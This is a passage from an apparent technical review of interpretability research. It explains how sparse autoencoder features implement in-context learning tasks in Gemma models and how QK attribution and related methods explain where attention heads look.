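Some of the remaining features are what the researchers call task-execution features. The one for antonyms, number 11618 in the layer 12 dictionary, is also active in ordinary text. In "hot and cold", for example, a feature of this kind is active on "and", before "cold" appears. The texts that activate 11618 most strongly include "both import and domestic" and "light and darkness, life and death". A feature for translation into English is active in phrases that give a foreign expression and then its English meaning, such as "joie de vivre (joy of life)".

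The researchers also measured where execution features are active in few-shot prompts. They added up each feature's activations by type of token, then averaged the shares across tasks. On average, arrows accounted for 89.8% of the activation, answers for 6.5% and inputs for 3.2%. This pattern is consistent with the features helping to prepare the next word.

The features may represent only part of the task. The 2024 post reports that the past-tense feature was most active wherever a past-tense verb was likely to come next, whether or not the present tense of the same verb came earlier. Its label could therefore be "a past-tense verb comes next" instead of "convert the present to the past". Alternatively, the post suggests, the sample of text may not have contained present and past forms of the same verb. If the simpler label is right, another part of the model must supply the particular verb.

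To test whether the features have a causal effect, Kharlapenko and colleagues added one feature at a time, with strength 15, at the arrow in prompts without examples. They measured the change in loss on 32 pairs for each task. Most features with a strong effect on one task had little effect on unrelated tasks.

The main chart of these results makes the separation look cleaner than it was. The researchers rescaled the effects within each task so that the best feature scored 1 and the worst 0, set scores below 0.2 to zero, and left out features with weak effects on every task. The best feature for a task therefore scores 1 even if it helps only a little. An unscaled version of the chart supports the more modest claim that each task vector generally contains just a few features that clearly improve its own task, while the others have weaker and less specific effects.

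An execution feature need not specify the whole task. For example, the tasks of translating English into Italian, French and Spanish share a feature for switching from English to a foreign language, so that feature can't determine which language to use. (The 2025 paper calls these tasks "translation-to-English", but its label for the feature and the 2024 post both indicate the opposite direction.) The cleaned vectors for these tasks also included features that are active on foreign text, which the researchers believe encode the target language.

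In Gemma-2 2B, execution features were about as specific to their tasks as in Gemma-1 2B, but no single strength worked for all of them. The researchers tried strengths from 30 to 300 and chose one for each feature.

### Finding circuits made of features

Steering shows what an execution feature can do, but not what activates it in a normal prompt. To trace this, the team adapted the method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). Earlier circuits consisted of attention heads or neurons, each of which may do several unrelated things. *Sparse Feature Circuits* used SAE features as the nodes instead. It also gave each SAE an error node for the part of the activation that its features fail to reconstruct.

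The method ranks nodes by their indirect effect (IE), much as Todd and colleagues ranked attention heads. Here it is the change in a measure m when a node's value goes from a to a′. After "The manager", for instance, m could be the probability of "are" minus that of "is". The value a′ could come from the prompt "The managers", or it could be zero, which removes the feature. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every node, and there may be hundreds of thousands of nodes. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once, from one forward and one backward pass:

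IE ≈ (∂m/∂a)(a′ − a)

For a feature with strength z and direction d, the derivative of m with respect to z is g · d, where g is the gradient of m with respect to the activation that the SAE decomposes. Removing the feature therefore changes m by an estimated −z(g · d). If z is 4 and g · d is 0.3, removing the feature should lower m by about 1.2.

The estimate assumes that m changes linearly with the feature's strength, which isn't always true. Suppose m rises by 1 for each unit of strength up to 2, then stays flat. At strength 4 the gradient is zero, so the estimate is zero, although removing the feature would lower m by 2. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that combines gradients from several points between the two values.

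Kharlapenko and colleagues had a larger model, with about 30 times as many parameters as the one Marks and colleagues had studied, and more complicated prompts. The original method didn't work without changes. They made these:

- **Nodes by token type.** A feature has one node for arrows, another for answers, and others for inputs, newlines, the opening instruction and any remaining tokens. Each node combines the feature's effects over all tokens of its type. Researchers can then remove a feature on the answers while leaving it alone at the arrows.
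- **All answers except the first.** In "hot → cold, big → small, fast → slow", the measure includes "small" and "slow" but not "cold", because no example comes before "hot". When the measure used only the last answer, task-relevant features often seemed to have large negative effects at the other pairs. The researchers suspected that the gradients had become too small or that copying mattered more for the last answer in such repetitive prompts.
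- **Zeros instead of means.** They removed features by setting them to zero, a natural value for an SAE feature because it is usually inactive.
- **Later layers only.** They searched layers 10 to 17, counting from 0, which are the last eight of the 18. Marks and colleagues had left out two layers of six.

The researchers restricted the analysis to later layers partly because earlier layers mostly process individual tokens and partly because the gradient estimates there were poor. They checked the estimates by removing nodes one at a time and measuring the real effects. The correlation between the two was fairly low before layer 6, and for attention and MLP features it became adequate only in the last third of the model.

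Later methods try to reduce these difficulties. In the interim report *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, training a mask to keep or remove each feature worked considerably better than ranking features by gradient estimates and applying a threshold. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use sparse linear regression to predict features from those in earlier layers. This takes less compute because it needs no backward passes, but it identifies dependencies between activations without intervening on them.

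### Features that recognise a completed task

The circuit search revealed the task-detection features. On average, 96.8% of their activation in few-shot prompts was on the answers, and almost all the rest was on the inputs. The antonym-detection feature, number 11050, is also active in ordinary text where a contrast has just been completed, such as a mention of a short-term and then a long-term target, or of morning services and then an evening service.

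Kharlapenko and colleagues extracted detection features with a variant of cleaning. They put an uninformative pair, "X → Y", before the query and added the vector at "Y" instead of at the arrow. The method worked best at layers 10 and 11, just before the execution features at layer 12. Most detection features lowered the loss only on their own task or similar ones.

The researchers tested whether detection features activate execution features, using the strongest feature of each kind for every task. They removed the detection feature's direction while holding the attention patterns fixed, and measured how much the execution feature's activation fell. It fell substantially for most tasks. Removing one translation task's detection feature also affected the execution features of the other translation tasks, which suggests that these tasks share part of their circuit.

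Removing the detection feature had unusually little effect on two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. For professions, the strongest detection feature responds to the word "journalist" and its relatives. The researchers report that detection for some tasks was split among features for individual words, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their SAEs. That could explain the small effect for professions, since removing a "journalist" feature should do little when the answers are "actor" and "painter". It doesn't explain the "-ing" result, because that task's detection feature is active on "-ing" forms in general.

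Some detection features also seem to be less specific than their names imply. The capitals feature is active on capital cities even when the text doesn't mention their countries. Such a feature can't distinguish "France → Paris" from "France → London", a difference that mattered a great deal in Bakalova and colleagues' patching experiments on Gemma-2 2B. At least in that model, something else must represent whether the answer matches the input.

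### The antonym prompt, step by step

Put together, these results give the following account of "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" in Gemma-1 2B:

1. Layers 0 to 9 process the words. By layer 11, the residual stream at "cold" and "small" contains the antonym detection feature.
2. Attention heads at the final arrow read from these answers and add information about them to the stream. In the antonym circuit that Kharlapenko and colleagues present, one attention-output feature carries most of this signal.
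3. At the arrow, MLP features and residual-stream features for antonym execution become active. By layer 12 these include 11618.
4. Later layers combine this signal with "fast" and produce "slow".

The middle two steps have the most support, which comes from the circuit and from removing detection features. The researchers did not study the later attention and MLP layers in depth, so the last step explains little about how the model finds the word "slow".

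The first step leaves a larger gap. For feature 11050 to be active on "cold", earlier layers must already have related "cold" to "hot", and the circuit search starts at too late a layer to show how. The features thus show what information the answers contribute, which function vectors left open, but not how the model recognises two words as opposites.

### How much of the behaviour the circuits keep

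To check whether a circuit C is complete enough to do the task, Kharlapenko and colleagues used the faithfulness formula from Marks and colleagues:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the performance of the full model, m(C) is the performance when only the circuit's nodes remain, and m(∅) is the performance when no nodes remain. A perfect circuit scores 1, and the nodes outside it should score 0 when tested on their own.

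Circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of about 0.6 on prompts that the researchers hadn't used to find them, similar to the faithfulness in the more complex cases that Marks and colleagues studied. When the researchers removed nodes only in layers 11 and 12, 10 to 60 nodes were enough for the same score.

A circuit with a faithfulness score of 0.6 could answer far fewer than 60% of the queries correctly. Suppose m is the average log-probability of the correct answer, and it is −0.5 for the full model, −8 with no nodes and −3.5 for the circuit (invented figures). Faithfulness is then 4.5 / 7.5, or 0.6. But a log-probability of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of 61%, and −3.5 to only 3%.

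The 500 nodes also don't describe the whole model, because the search takes the output of the first ten layers as given. Some of the nodes may be error nodes, which have no readable meaning.

Removing features from the circuit also suggested that the mechanism is widely spread. Kharlapenko and colleagues had to remove several hundred features to damage performance, while Marks and colleagues had needed to remove only tens. Kharlapenko's group also often saw several competing detection and execution features for the same task, and these could partly replace one another.

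The circuits were nevertheless specific to their tasks. For each task, the researchers removed the most important nodes until faithfulness fell to 0.3, then tested every other task with the same nodes missing. The removal mostly harmed the original task. The main exceptions were closely related tasks, such as translation between different languages, or naming the language of a person and of a place. The harm would have spread much more widely if removing hundreds of features had simply broken the model.

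### Does cleaning find features that the model uses?

Cleaning keeps features that lower the answer loss in prompts without examples, so it is unsurprising that these features steer such prompts well. Gradient descent could also find a combination of features that produces "slow" through a computation the model doesn't use when it has real examples.

This worry is most serious for detection features. In the 2024 post, vectors averaged over the answers usually didn't work when added at "Y", but their cleaned versions often did, so the optimisation must have supplied much of the effect. The post rates the method's faithfulness to the original behaviour or task vector as low. It also warns of an illusion known from patching experiments, in which an intervention can change the output through a direction that normally has no influence on it.

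The same post gives some evidence against the worry. Starting from random weights didn't work, so the result depends on information already in the task vector. Cleaned vectors also generalised beyond the prompts used to make them. A vector for translating single words from English to Spanish gave a loss of 18.1 on whole sentences, and the cleaned version lowered this to 14.7.

The most direct test used layer 4 of Phi-3, an early layer where features are hard to interpret. The researchers cleaned a vector at that layer, added it there, and examined the residual stream at layer 18. The residual stream contained many of the same features as an ordinary layer 18 task vector, and the task-related ones were relatively stronger. The cleaned vector seems to have started the model's usual process for building a task vector, though it could have done so in an unusual way.

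The circuit search provides better support, since it uses prompts with examples and doesn't depend on cleaning. Both detection and execution features had large estimated effects in this search. The execution features were also active at the arrows without any steering.

Subtracting features from prompts with examples gave less clear results. If the model relies on the antonym execution feature, removing its direction at every arrow should harm antonyms more than other tasks. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this on prompts with 32 examples. For each feature, they chose a strength that lowered accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. A few features had the expected effect, but the harm was much less specific than the benefit from adding features. Removing features unrelated to any one task also did considerable harm. The researchers concluded that steering alone may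 not be enough to analyse the mechanism.

A reader of the 2024 post suggested a simpler alternative to cleaning, which is to subtract the average for prompts with the same format but random pairs. This would remove what all lists of examples have in common without optimising anything for the right answer. It would be a useful comparison, but the 2025 paper compares cleaning only with the original task vector, plain SAE reconstruction and two versions of ITO, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement subtraction could achieve.

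The detection experiment is also limited because it holds the attention patterns fixed. It shows that information from a detection feature helps activate an execution feature once a head has read that information. It can't show whether the detection feature also causes the head to attend to "cold". If it does, the experiment understates the feature's influence.

### Tests in other models and on other tasks

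Researchers have studied the detection-to-execution circuit most closely in one model, Gemma-1 2B, on tasks whose answers are single words or short names. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks are only a small part of in-context learning. They also point out that discrete task features presuppose task recognition, in which the model identifies a task it already knows, rather than task learning, in which it learns a new one from the prompt.

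Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, chose features without using their effect on the answer. They studied layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B with SAEs of 65,000 features, and selected features that were active at the last token in at least 90% of a task's examples, including examples with very different words. They then set these features to zero at that token. As a control, they removed equally many other features with similar frequency and strength. The results for a top-k SAE were:

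| Task | Features removed | Accuracy | Accuracy after removing control features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying what followed an earlier sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Giving the label assigned to certain words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying rules about invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The test included only examples that the intact model answered correctly, so the starting accuracy was 100%. It shows that small sets of features at the position before the answer matter in a second model, even for tasks with arbitrary labels or invented words. Such a test is important because features can track a task without contributing to it. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, three to five SAE features typically tracked quantities such as the number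 of marked tokens, but removing them barely lowered accuracy.

The features that Hoang and colleagues selected aren't necessarily execution features. A feature for "an answer comes next in this list" would also be active in 90% of the examples. The copying and labelling sets share four of their ten distinct features, which suggests that some of the selected features are general ones like this. The results also depend on the dictionary. With a standard ReLU SAE, removing 27 features lowered translation accuracy only to 89.9%.

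Hoang and colleagues also tested whether removing the same feature always changes the output scores in the same direction. Of 239 selected features, counted across tasks and SAEs, only three had a consistent effect. Most of the others had no clear pattern, and the analysis could not assign one to 159. An execution feature could still have inconsistent effects, because the antonym feature should promote "slow" after "fast" and "cold" after "hot". The tokens a feature promotes in one prompt are therefore a poor guide to its role.

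*PULSE* (Hao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on longer answers by studying which examples to put in a prompt. For each of 64 queries, the study compared 32 sets of examples in pairs. It scored each SAE feature by how consistently the feature was more active with the set that helped the model more. In Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, it then used these scores to choose among new sets of examples for four classification tasks.

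With one example per prompt, Gemma-2 2B averaged 65.2% accuracy when the example was selected by the feature scores, 58.2% when it was selected by overall similarity in SAE features, and 50.2% when it was selected at random. With eight examples, the figures were 75.6%, 73.7% and 71.3%. A related method for retrieving individual examples also helped with writing sentences and, in Llama-3.1 8B, with maths word problems, where accuracy was 3.2 percentage points higher than with the best alternative.

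These results extend the use of SAE features to richer tasks, but they provide little evidence for the detection and execution circuit. The scores use about 1,000 features in Gemma-2 2B and 4,000 in Llama-3.1 8B, too many for a person to label one by one. Hao and colleagues also average each feature's activity over all the tokens in the prompt, so we can't tell from a high score whether the feature is active on the answers, at the position before the next answer, or somewhere else. Removing the high-scoring features separately at each of these positions would show whether the same split between detection and execution holds when the answer is a sentence or a calculation.

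## Why attention heads look where they do, described in features

The experiments on task-detection features in Gemma-1 2B did not explain why a head at the final arrow attends to "cold" rather than "hot" or a comma. That depends on the head's QK circuit. Researchers first used sparse features to describe the outputs of attention layers, and later the attention scores.

### Features in the output of attention layers

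In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) worked mostly with GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They trained one SAE per layer on the concatenated outputs of all 12 heads, before the layer's output matrix combines them. Each feature's direction therefore has 12 slices, one per head. Each slice's share of the total length of all 12 roughly measures how much that head contributes to the feature.

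Many of the features concern induction. In a small two-layer model, one feature represents the prediction, by induction, that "board" comes next. In "blackboard: shared black", it is active on the second "black" because "board" followed the first. The researchers found hundreds of such features, each for a particular next token. In a million tokens, the feature was inactive in 68 cases that fitted the "board" pattern. In all of them "board" was a poor prediction, often because induction more strongly supported another token.

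The features also helped to explain why a model has several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, called 5.1 and 5.5. The features most closely associated with head 5.1 were active where at least two tokens in a row matched, as in "A B C … A B", which suggested that this head needs a longer match. Kissane and colleagues then tested the idea without using the SAE:

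| Test | Head 5.1 | Head 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction score on random tokens, one matching token | below 0.3 | about 0.7 |
| Induction score on random tokens, longer match | above 0.7 | higher than with one token |
| Ordinary text with a longer match, cut to one token | falls from 0.55 to 0.05 | stays at 0.43 |

So the two heads do at least partly different jobs. This explanation covers only one pair of heads in one small model, and other induction heads may still be true duplicates.

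Most heads seem to have more than one role. The researchers inspected the ten features most closely associated with each of the 144 heads, and judged all ten to be closely related for only 14 heads. They infer that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. For instance, one head in layer 10 copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps complete web addresses. Ablating it raised the loss on each task more than ablating any other head in that layer did. The 90% figure is a rough estimate, because people judged a small sample of features by eye.

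This work describes what heads write. It doesn't explain their attention patterns, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge.

### The gap in attribution graphs

The same gap appeared in a more ambitious method. An attribution graph shows which features led to a particular output on a particular prompt. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The nodes of the graph are the tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors that the features leave. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

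edge(s → t) = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the strength of s and w_st is the weight of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its input, so a researcher can read off how much each source contributed.

The sum works only if every connection is linear. Attention weights aren't linear, because each one depends on features at both positions and on every competing position. Ameisen and colleagues therefore freeze the attention patterns at the values they had on the prompt. The graph then shows what the heads copied, but not why they attended to the positions they copied it from.

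One example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. The prompt begins "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally" and breaks off in the next sentence, just after a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". The attribution graph for this completion has an edge from the "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" instead of "visiting", which is central to induction. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

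### Expanding an attention score

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap with QK attribution, which writes an attention score as a sum of terms, each pairing one feature at the query position with one at the key position. They start from SAEs trained on the residual stream. Let u_i be the direction of feature i, a_i its strength at the query position and c_i its strength at the key position. Then

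x_q = Σ_i a_i u_i + r_q

x_k = Σ_j c_j u_j + r_k

where r_q and r_k contain the SAE's bias and whatever it fails to reconstruct. Putting both sums into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i c_j G_ij + terms that contain r_q or r_k

G_ij = (u_i W_Q) · (u_j W_K) / √d

G_ij measures how strongly the head pairs feature i in a query with feature j in a key. When it is negative, the pair reduces the score.

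Suppose the text about Aunt Sally also mentions someone called Tom. In this invented example, the query position is the second "Aunt", where the features "a name comes next" and "aunt or uncle" are active with strengths 2 and 3. At "Sally", the feature "first name" has strength 4 and "name of an aunt or uncle" has strength 2. G is 0.5 for the pair about names in general, 1 for the pair about aunts and uncles, and 0 for the mixed pairs.

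| | "first name" (4) | "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next" (2) | 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4 | 0 |
| "aunt or uncle" (3) | 0 | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 |

The score for "Sally" is 10. "Tom" has only the first-name feature, also with strength 4, so its score is 4. If these were the only two tokens, "Sally" would receive e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁴), or 99.8%, of the attention. Without the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally", each token would score 4 and receive 50%.

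The pair about names adds 4 to the scores of both "Sally" and "Tom", so it doesn't help the head choose between them. A large term at one position can therefore be irrelevant to the choice, and a researcher also has to look at the terms for competing positions.

If 100 features were active at each position, there would be 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and inspect the largest. Many current models complicate this further by rotating queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so the score contains information about position that isn't in the residual stream.

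The G_ij depend only on the weights, so researchers can also study them without a prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) used a related approach to measure how each feature's direction affects the queries and keys of the next layer. In Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, features were most involved in attention in the middle layers.

### Head loadings

A QK attribution explains one head's score, but a model has many heads, and most contribute nothing to a given edge. A head loading is the part of an edge that passes through a particular head. If source feature s and target feature t have strengths a_s and a_t, then for head h

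loading_h = a_s a_t × (u_s W_V W_O) · u_t × weight_h

where W_V and W_O belong to that head, and weight_h is its attention from the target's position to the source's. For strengths of 4 and 2 and an OV product of 0.5, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading of 3.6. With a weight of 0.05, its loading is only 0.2.

This calculation is practical only if the features are one layer apart, because over several layers information can pass through chains of heads. With 20 heads per layer, there are 21 options at each layer (one of the heads, or none), which gives about 4 million routes over five layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore use SAEs at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. The drawback is that SAEs don't provide the linear account of the MLPs that transcoders do, so an edge through an MLP may hold only for the prompt being studied.

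### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

Kamath and colleagues used these tools to re-examine the sentence about Aunt Sally. A small set of heads carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt". The heads' attention scores came from two kinds of match, one with names in general and the other with names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, the researchers chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in these heads, but only where the features entered the QK circuit, so the values the heads could copy stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. It could still tell that an aunt's name should come next, but no longer took the name from the text.

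They had to intervene on this many heads partly because other heads seemed to compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many had the same effect.

Kamath and colleagues also examined how "Sally" came to contain information about "Aunt". In the literal induction circuit, a previous-token head supplies this information by attending one position back. Here, the heads that supplied it had high attention scores because a "first name" feature at "Sally" matched a feature for titles before names, which is active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". These heads seem to rely more on a rule about names and titles than on one about position. But the analysis left out position, so it can't show how much position and the feature match each contribute. Position should matter if the text mentions several people with titles.

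The longer name "Aunt Mary Sue" shows more clearly how matches combine. After it has appeared once, the model completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". One strong term in the attention score paired "Mary" in the query with "token after 'Mary'" in the key, much as in literal induction. Another paired the feature for names of aunts and uncles with itself. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little.

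A single pair of directions therefore can't describe the match. If it could, the table of contributions would have rank one, and two large diagonal entries would produce large off-diagonal entries too. The invented table above, with entries 4 and 6 and zeros elsewhere, also has rank two. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic simplification because they also saw other terms, including a general bias toward names.

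The aunt examples are good evidence that a match can involve meaning, although the word "Aunt" also recurs in both texts. A prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Uncle" would test whether the match depends on the word or the category. The evidence comes from individual prompts, and Anthropic hasn't published the model's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the interventions on it.

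### Heads for opposites, and for answers that fit

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes 'Le contraire de "petit" est "' with "grand", the French word for "large". An earlier attribution graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", and the researchers suspected that these edges passed through "opposite heads", whose OV circuits reverse a word's meaning.

Head loadings supported this idea, because a limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". QK attribution suggested how these heads become active at the right moment. Features for "opposite" in the query and features for adjectives in the key both raised the attention score. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the query, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" or French words with a similar meaning, such as "faible". Suppressing the adjective features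 in the key had a similar but smaller effect.

Such heads could explain how later layers in Gemma-1 2B find "slow" when given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", which the account of that prompt leaves out. If that model has opposite heads too, the execution feature might take the place of the "opposite" features in the query and direct the heads to "fast". This is conjecture, since the French sentence states the task with the word "contraire", and Kamath and colleagues leave in-context learning from examples to future work. QK attribution at the final arrow of a few-shot prompt would test this idea.

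Their study also found heads that check whether two things fit together. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". With "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key, attention scores rose in one group of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, and fell in another, the discordance heads. "Red" had the opposite effect. Each group then added different information about whether the statement was plausible. The researchers found little sign of the mechanism they had expected, in which the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the one in the question.

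Replacing one "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Much of the computation in these heads consists of choosing where to attend, and a graph with frozen attention patterns would omit it.

Concordance heads might also help a model recognise examples, though this too is conjecture. A concordance head at "Paris" could distinguish "France → Paris" from "France → London", which the capitals detection feature in Gemma-1 2B can't do.

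### Fuzzy matches with literal copies

Individual prompts can give a misleading picture of a head, which may behave differently on other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool that shows a head's attention patterns on examples from a large body of text, along with its QK attributions. They also compute OV attributions, which pair a feature at the attended position with a feature that the head writes.

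One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku performs fuzzy induction, matching tokens that share a property instead of requiring them to be identical. In one poem, the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hadn't appeared earlier in the poem, so literal induction couldn't have produced this attention pattern.

The main term in the QK circuit's attention score paired a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. All the approximate matching happens in this circuit. The OV circuit was much simpler and paired "the current token is a line break" with "say a line break", as in literal induction. The head thus predicts that the line will end after "gleam" because an earlier line ended after a word with the same vowel sound.

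The "waxwing" experiments on concept induction heads gave evidence of the reverse, an abstract copy after a match that might be literal.

Luger and colleagues found other fuzzy induction heads that match words across languages, antonyms, the first items of two lists, and "aunt" with "uncle". These heads were typically in the middle layers, while induction heads in early layers often copied the token that followed a literal match.

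Another head selects answers to multiple-choice questions. For a question about the year in which World War II ended, it attends to the tokens around "1945" and retrieves that option's letter, B. Its attention scores depend on a "correct answer" feature in the key. Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, and report that the results supported the mechanism. They could not trace how the model computes the feature, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

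Multiple-choice questions are a small part of what this head does, and none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It was also active on a sentiment classification example and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the OV circuit copied information stored at the attended position, while the QK circuit matched something the model had marked as relevant to a feature indicating that the model was about to use it.

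The features differed each time. However, the head's key weights map "correct answer" and other features for relevant content to similar directions, even though these features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function. They aren't fully convinced, because they have examined only a handful of examples and can't yet define that function precisely enough to test it on others.

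Features also explain some attention that the words alone do not. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at "a", which raised the later head's attention score. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

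One hypothesis was that the head attends to things that don't belong with the current word. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed four cities from one country and one from another, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. However, this rule explained only part of the head's behaviour on ordinary text.

### Obstacles

**One attention head can do several jobs.** An early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model measure line width. It also attends from later to earlier parts of split words ("ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability") and years ("776" to "1" in "1776"). When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most, the three jobs formed separate clusters.

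An attention head can perform several functions without superposition because it can write along more than one direction. For example, it can write information about years and line widths along different directions, which later layers can read separately. A neuron writes along only one direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them.

The head's QK attributions for years pair "1" with the three digits after it, which suggests a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed this limit.

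A behaviour might also be spread over several heads, so that none of them can be understood alone. Researchers have produced this in small models, but Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in a large language model. The Aunt Sally experiment required changing many heads, but it isn't such a case if the extra heads were only backups.

An attention head compares queries and keys along as many directions as the head has dimensions, whereas an MLP neuron reads one direction and writes one. Many of a head's jobs may need only a few of these directions, as with the two matches for "Aunt Mary Sue". Others may need nearly all of them. The answer-selection head could be an example, since it seems to match many kinds of relevant content. If so, a list of the feature pairs it matches would be long even if the head had a single job.

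**Competition between positions.** The softmax makes each token's share of attention depend on the scores of all the tokens, so a feature can reduce attention to one token by raising another's score. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found many possible cases of this in GPT-2 Small. They described features in the outputs of attention heads with rules such as "active on 'then' if 'If' came earlier". About 100 such rules were enough to describe most features well, although the rules fitted less well in later layers.

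One feature was active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://". If the word "twitter" had also appeared, it drew attention away from "://" and weakened the feature. Distractors like this appeared in 5 to 25% of the examples that fitted a rule. When Friedman and colleagues added distracting words to the text, a group of features in the first layer became weaker with each added copy. QK attribution can show these effects if a researcher examines the competing positions, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way of finding the positions that matter.

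### Other ways to take attention apart

If attention heads are poor units of analysis, researchers can try to replace them with better ones. Attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and low-rank sparse attention each learn a large set of features for an attention layer, with only a few active at once. Contrastive covariance, a newer method, keeps the heads and isolates the part of a query-key match that depends on a chosen property.

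| Method | What it gives | Treatment of attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | features of the layer's output | starts after attention has taken place |
| Multi-token transcoder | features that carry information between tokens | mixes the model's own frozen patterns |
| Low-rank sparse attention | features with a replacement for the attention step | learns new QK circuits, each shared by a group of features |
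| Contrastive covariance | directions in a head's queries and keys | explains part of the model's own scores |

Each feature in the first three methods writes along a single direction. This should help when one head has several jobs, because information about years and about line widths can go to different features. It should also help when several heads share a job, because their combined output can still lie along one direction.

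A single direction is a poor fit for copying, however, because an induction head can copy "board", "leys" or any other token, and each needs its own direction. The methods therefore split one general operation into many features, which is probably why Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features for individual tokens. Low-rank sparse attention comes closest to explaining where a layer attends, but its QK circuits can use as many directions as an ordinary head's, so a researcher still has to interpret them. Luger and colleagues suggest trying all three methods on a few well-understood heads in early layers.

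Kamath and colleagues first tried multi-token transcoders and attention-output SAEs in attribution graphs, but these methods' errors accumulated from layer to layer and error nodes came to dominate the results. They then settled on SAEs of the residual stream.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid learned dictionaries altogether. To study how a head matches categories, for example, they collect queries q together with two kinds of key k. One kind has the same category as the query and the other doesn't, while other properties stay as similar as possible. They then compute

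ΔC = average of qᵀk for matching keys − average of qᵀk for other keys

Here q and k are row vectors, so qᵀk is a table of products, one for each pair of coordinates. Suppose a head has two coordinates, one for category and one for order, each equal to 1 or −1. The product of the query's and key's category coordinates is 1 for matching keys and −1 for the others. The order coordinate is the same for both kinds of key, so its products cancel. ΔC therefore has a 2 in the category entry and zeros elsewhere, so it has rank one and shows which coordinate the head uses for categories.

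In a real head, the property needn't lie along one coordinate. A singular value decomposition of ΔC then finds the relevant directions in the queries and keys and shows how many there are. In small trained heads, this method recovered the right number of directions when the head was wide enough to give each property its own, but failed when properties had to share them.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. They studied heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. In these heads, each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, needed only one direction. Swapping the five-dimensional part of the keys between a fruit and an animal moved attention from one to the other much more than swapping random directions did. The swap didn't move all the attention, so these heads must also use other information.

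Another task required more directions. The prompts listed nine items in labelled boxes, such as jam in box Z, and asked where one of them was. The heads could find the box from the item's place in the list, which took two or three directions, or from the item's identity, which took nine or ten. Exchanging both the order and identity parts moved most of the attention to the wrong box. The researchers also split a head's scores into order, identity and unexplained parts. In one example, the order part favoured a wrong box, which could be easy to miss in the final attention pattern.

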